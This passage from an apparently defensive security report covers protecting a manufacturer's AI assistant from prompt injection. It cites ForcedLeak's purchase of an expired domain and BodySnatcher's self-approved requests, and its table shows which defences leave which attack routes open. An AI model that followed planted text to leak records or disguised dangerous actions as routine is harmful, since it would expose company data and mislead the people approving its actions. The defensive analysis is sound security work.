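Permitted addresses need regular checks too. Someone else can buy an expired domain, as Noma did in ForcedLeak, and a trusted service may forward requests to any address it receives. The manufacturer could avoid some of these risks by allowing only fixed addresses and refusing any that the model has composed. On the public endpoint, though, the reply to the caller can also carry data out, and the company can't block it, so it has to limit which records the assistant can read.

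Human approval can catch an action that ordinary rules allow, such as an email to a genuine supplier with the wrong price list attached. It works best when requests are rare and show exactly what will happen. Willison worries about approval fatigue, in which people who see constant requests start to agree to all of them. He points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged. The CaMeL paper also lists approval fatigue among the system's limits. The manufacturer could reduce requests by letting the assistant email known contacts freely and requiring approval only for new recipients, payments and changes to bank details.

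The manufacturer should send each request for approval to a named employee through a separate login, so that attackers can't approve their own requests as they could in BodySnatcher. Ordinary code should fill in the recipient and the amount, because if the model writes the summary, planted text could make a dangerous action look routine.

### Which defence closes which route

| Defence | Content the model reads | Callers | Around the model |
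|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | Make attacks harder | Make direct injection harder, but don't check identity | Open |
| CaMeL | Closes it for actions its policies cover, but not for false answers | Helps only if the caller's identity is correct | Open |
| AttriGuard and AgentSys | Stop most tested attacks | Open | Open |
| Rule of Two | Limits theft, but not false answers | Limits what a caller can gain | Open |
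| Verified caller identity | Open | Closes impersonation, unless someone steals a login | Closes interfaces that would otherwise answer anyone |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Limit what planted text can reach | Limit each caller to its own records | Limit the use of a stolen token |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Close the channels they cover | Leave the reply open | Can hinder an intruder on the server, but not one using a stolen token elsewhere |
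| Human approval | Can stop an unusual action | Fails if the attacker receives the request | Open |

Chu claims to prove that a control in one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. The table mostly supports this, since a filter on emails can't detect a stolen database password. But a control can limit an attack without detecting it. A token that opens only one supplier's orders reduces the damage that planted text, a dishonest caller or a thief can do with it, so it may be a better early investment for the manufacturer than another filter.

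A model that never obeyed planted text would still not have protected McKinsey's database or an Ollama server with the Bleeding Llama flaw. Closing the route around the model takes ordinary security work. The manufacturer has to put a login on every interface, install updates quickly, make system prompts read-only for the application, and keep stored credentials off machines that outsiders can reach. It also needs an up-to-date list of its model servers, MCP servers and connectors, so that none is forgotten when it needs to be updated or switched off.
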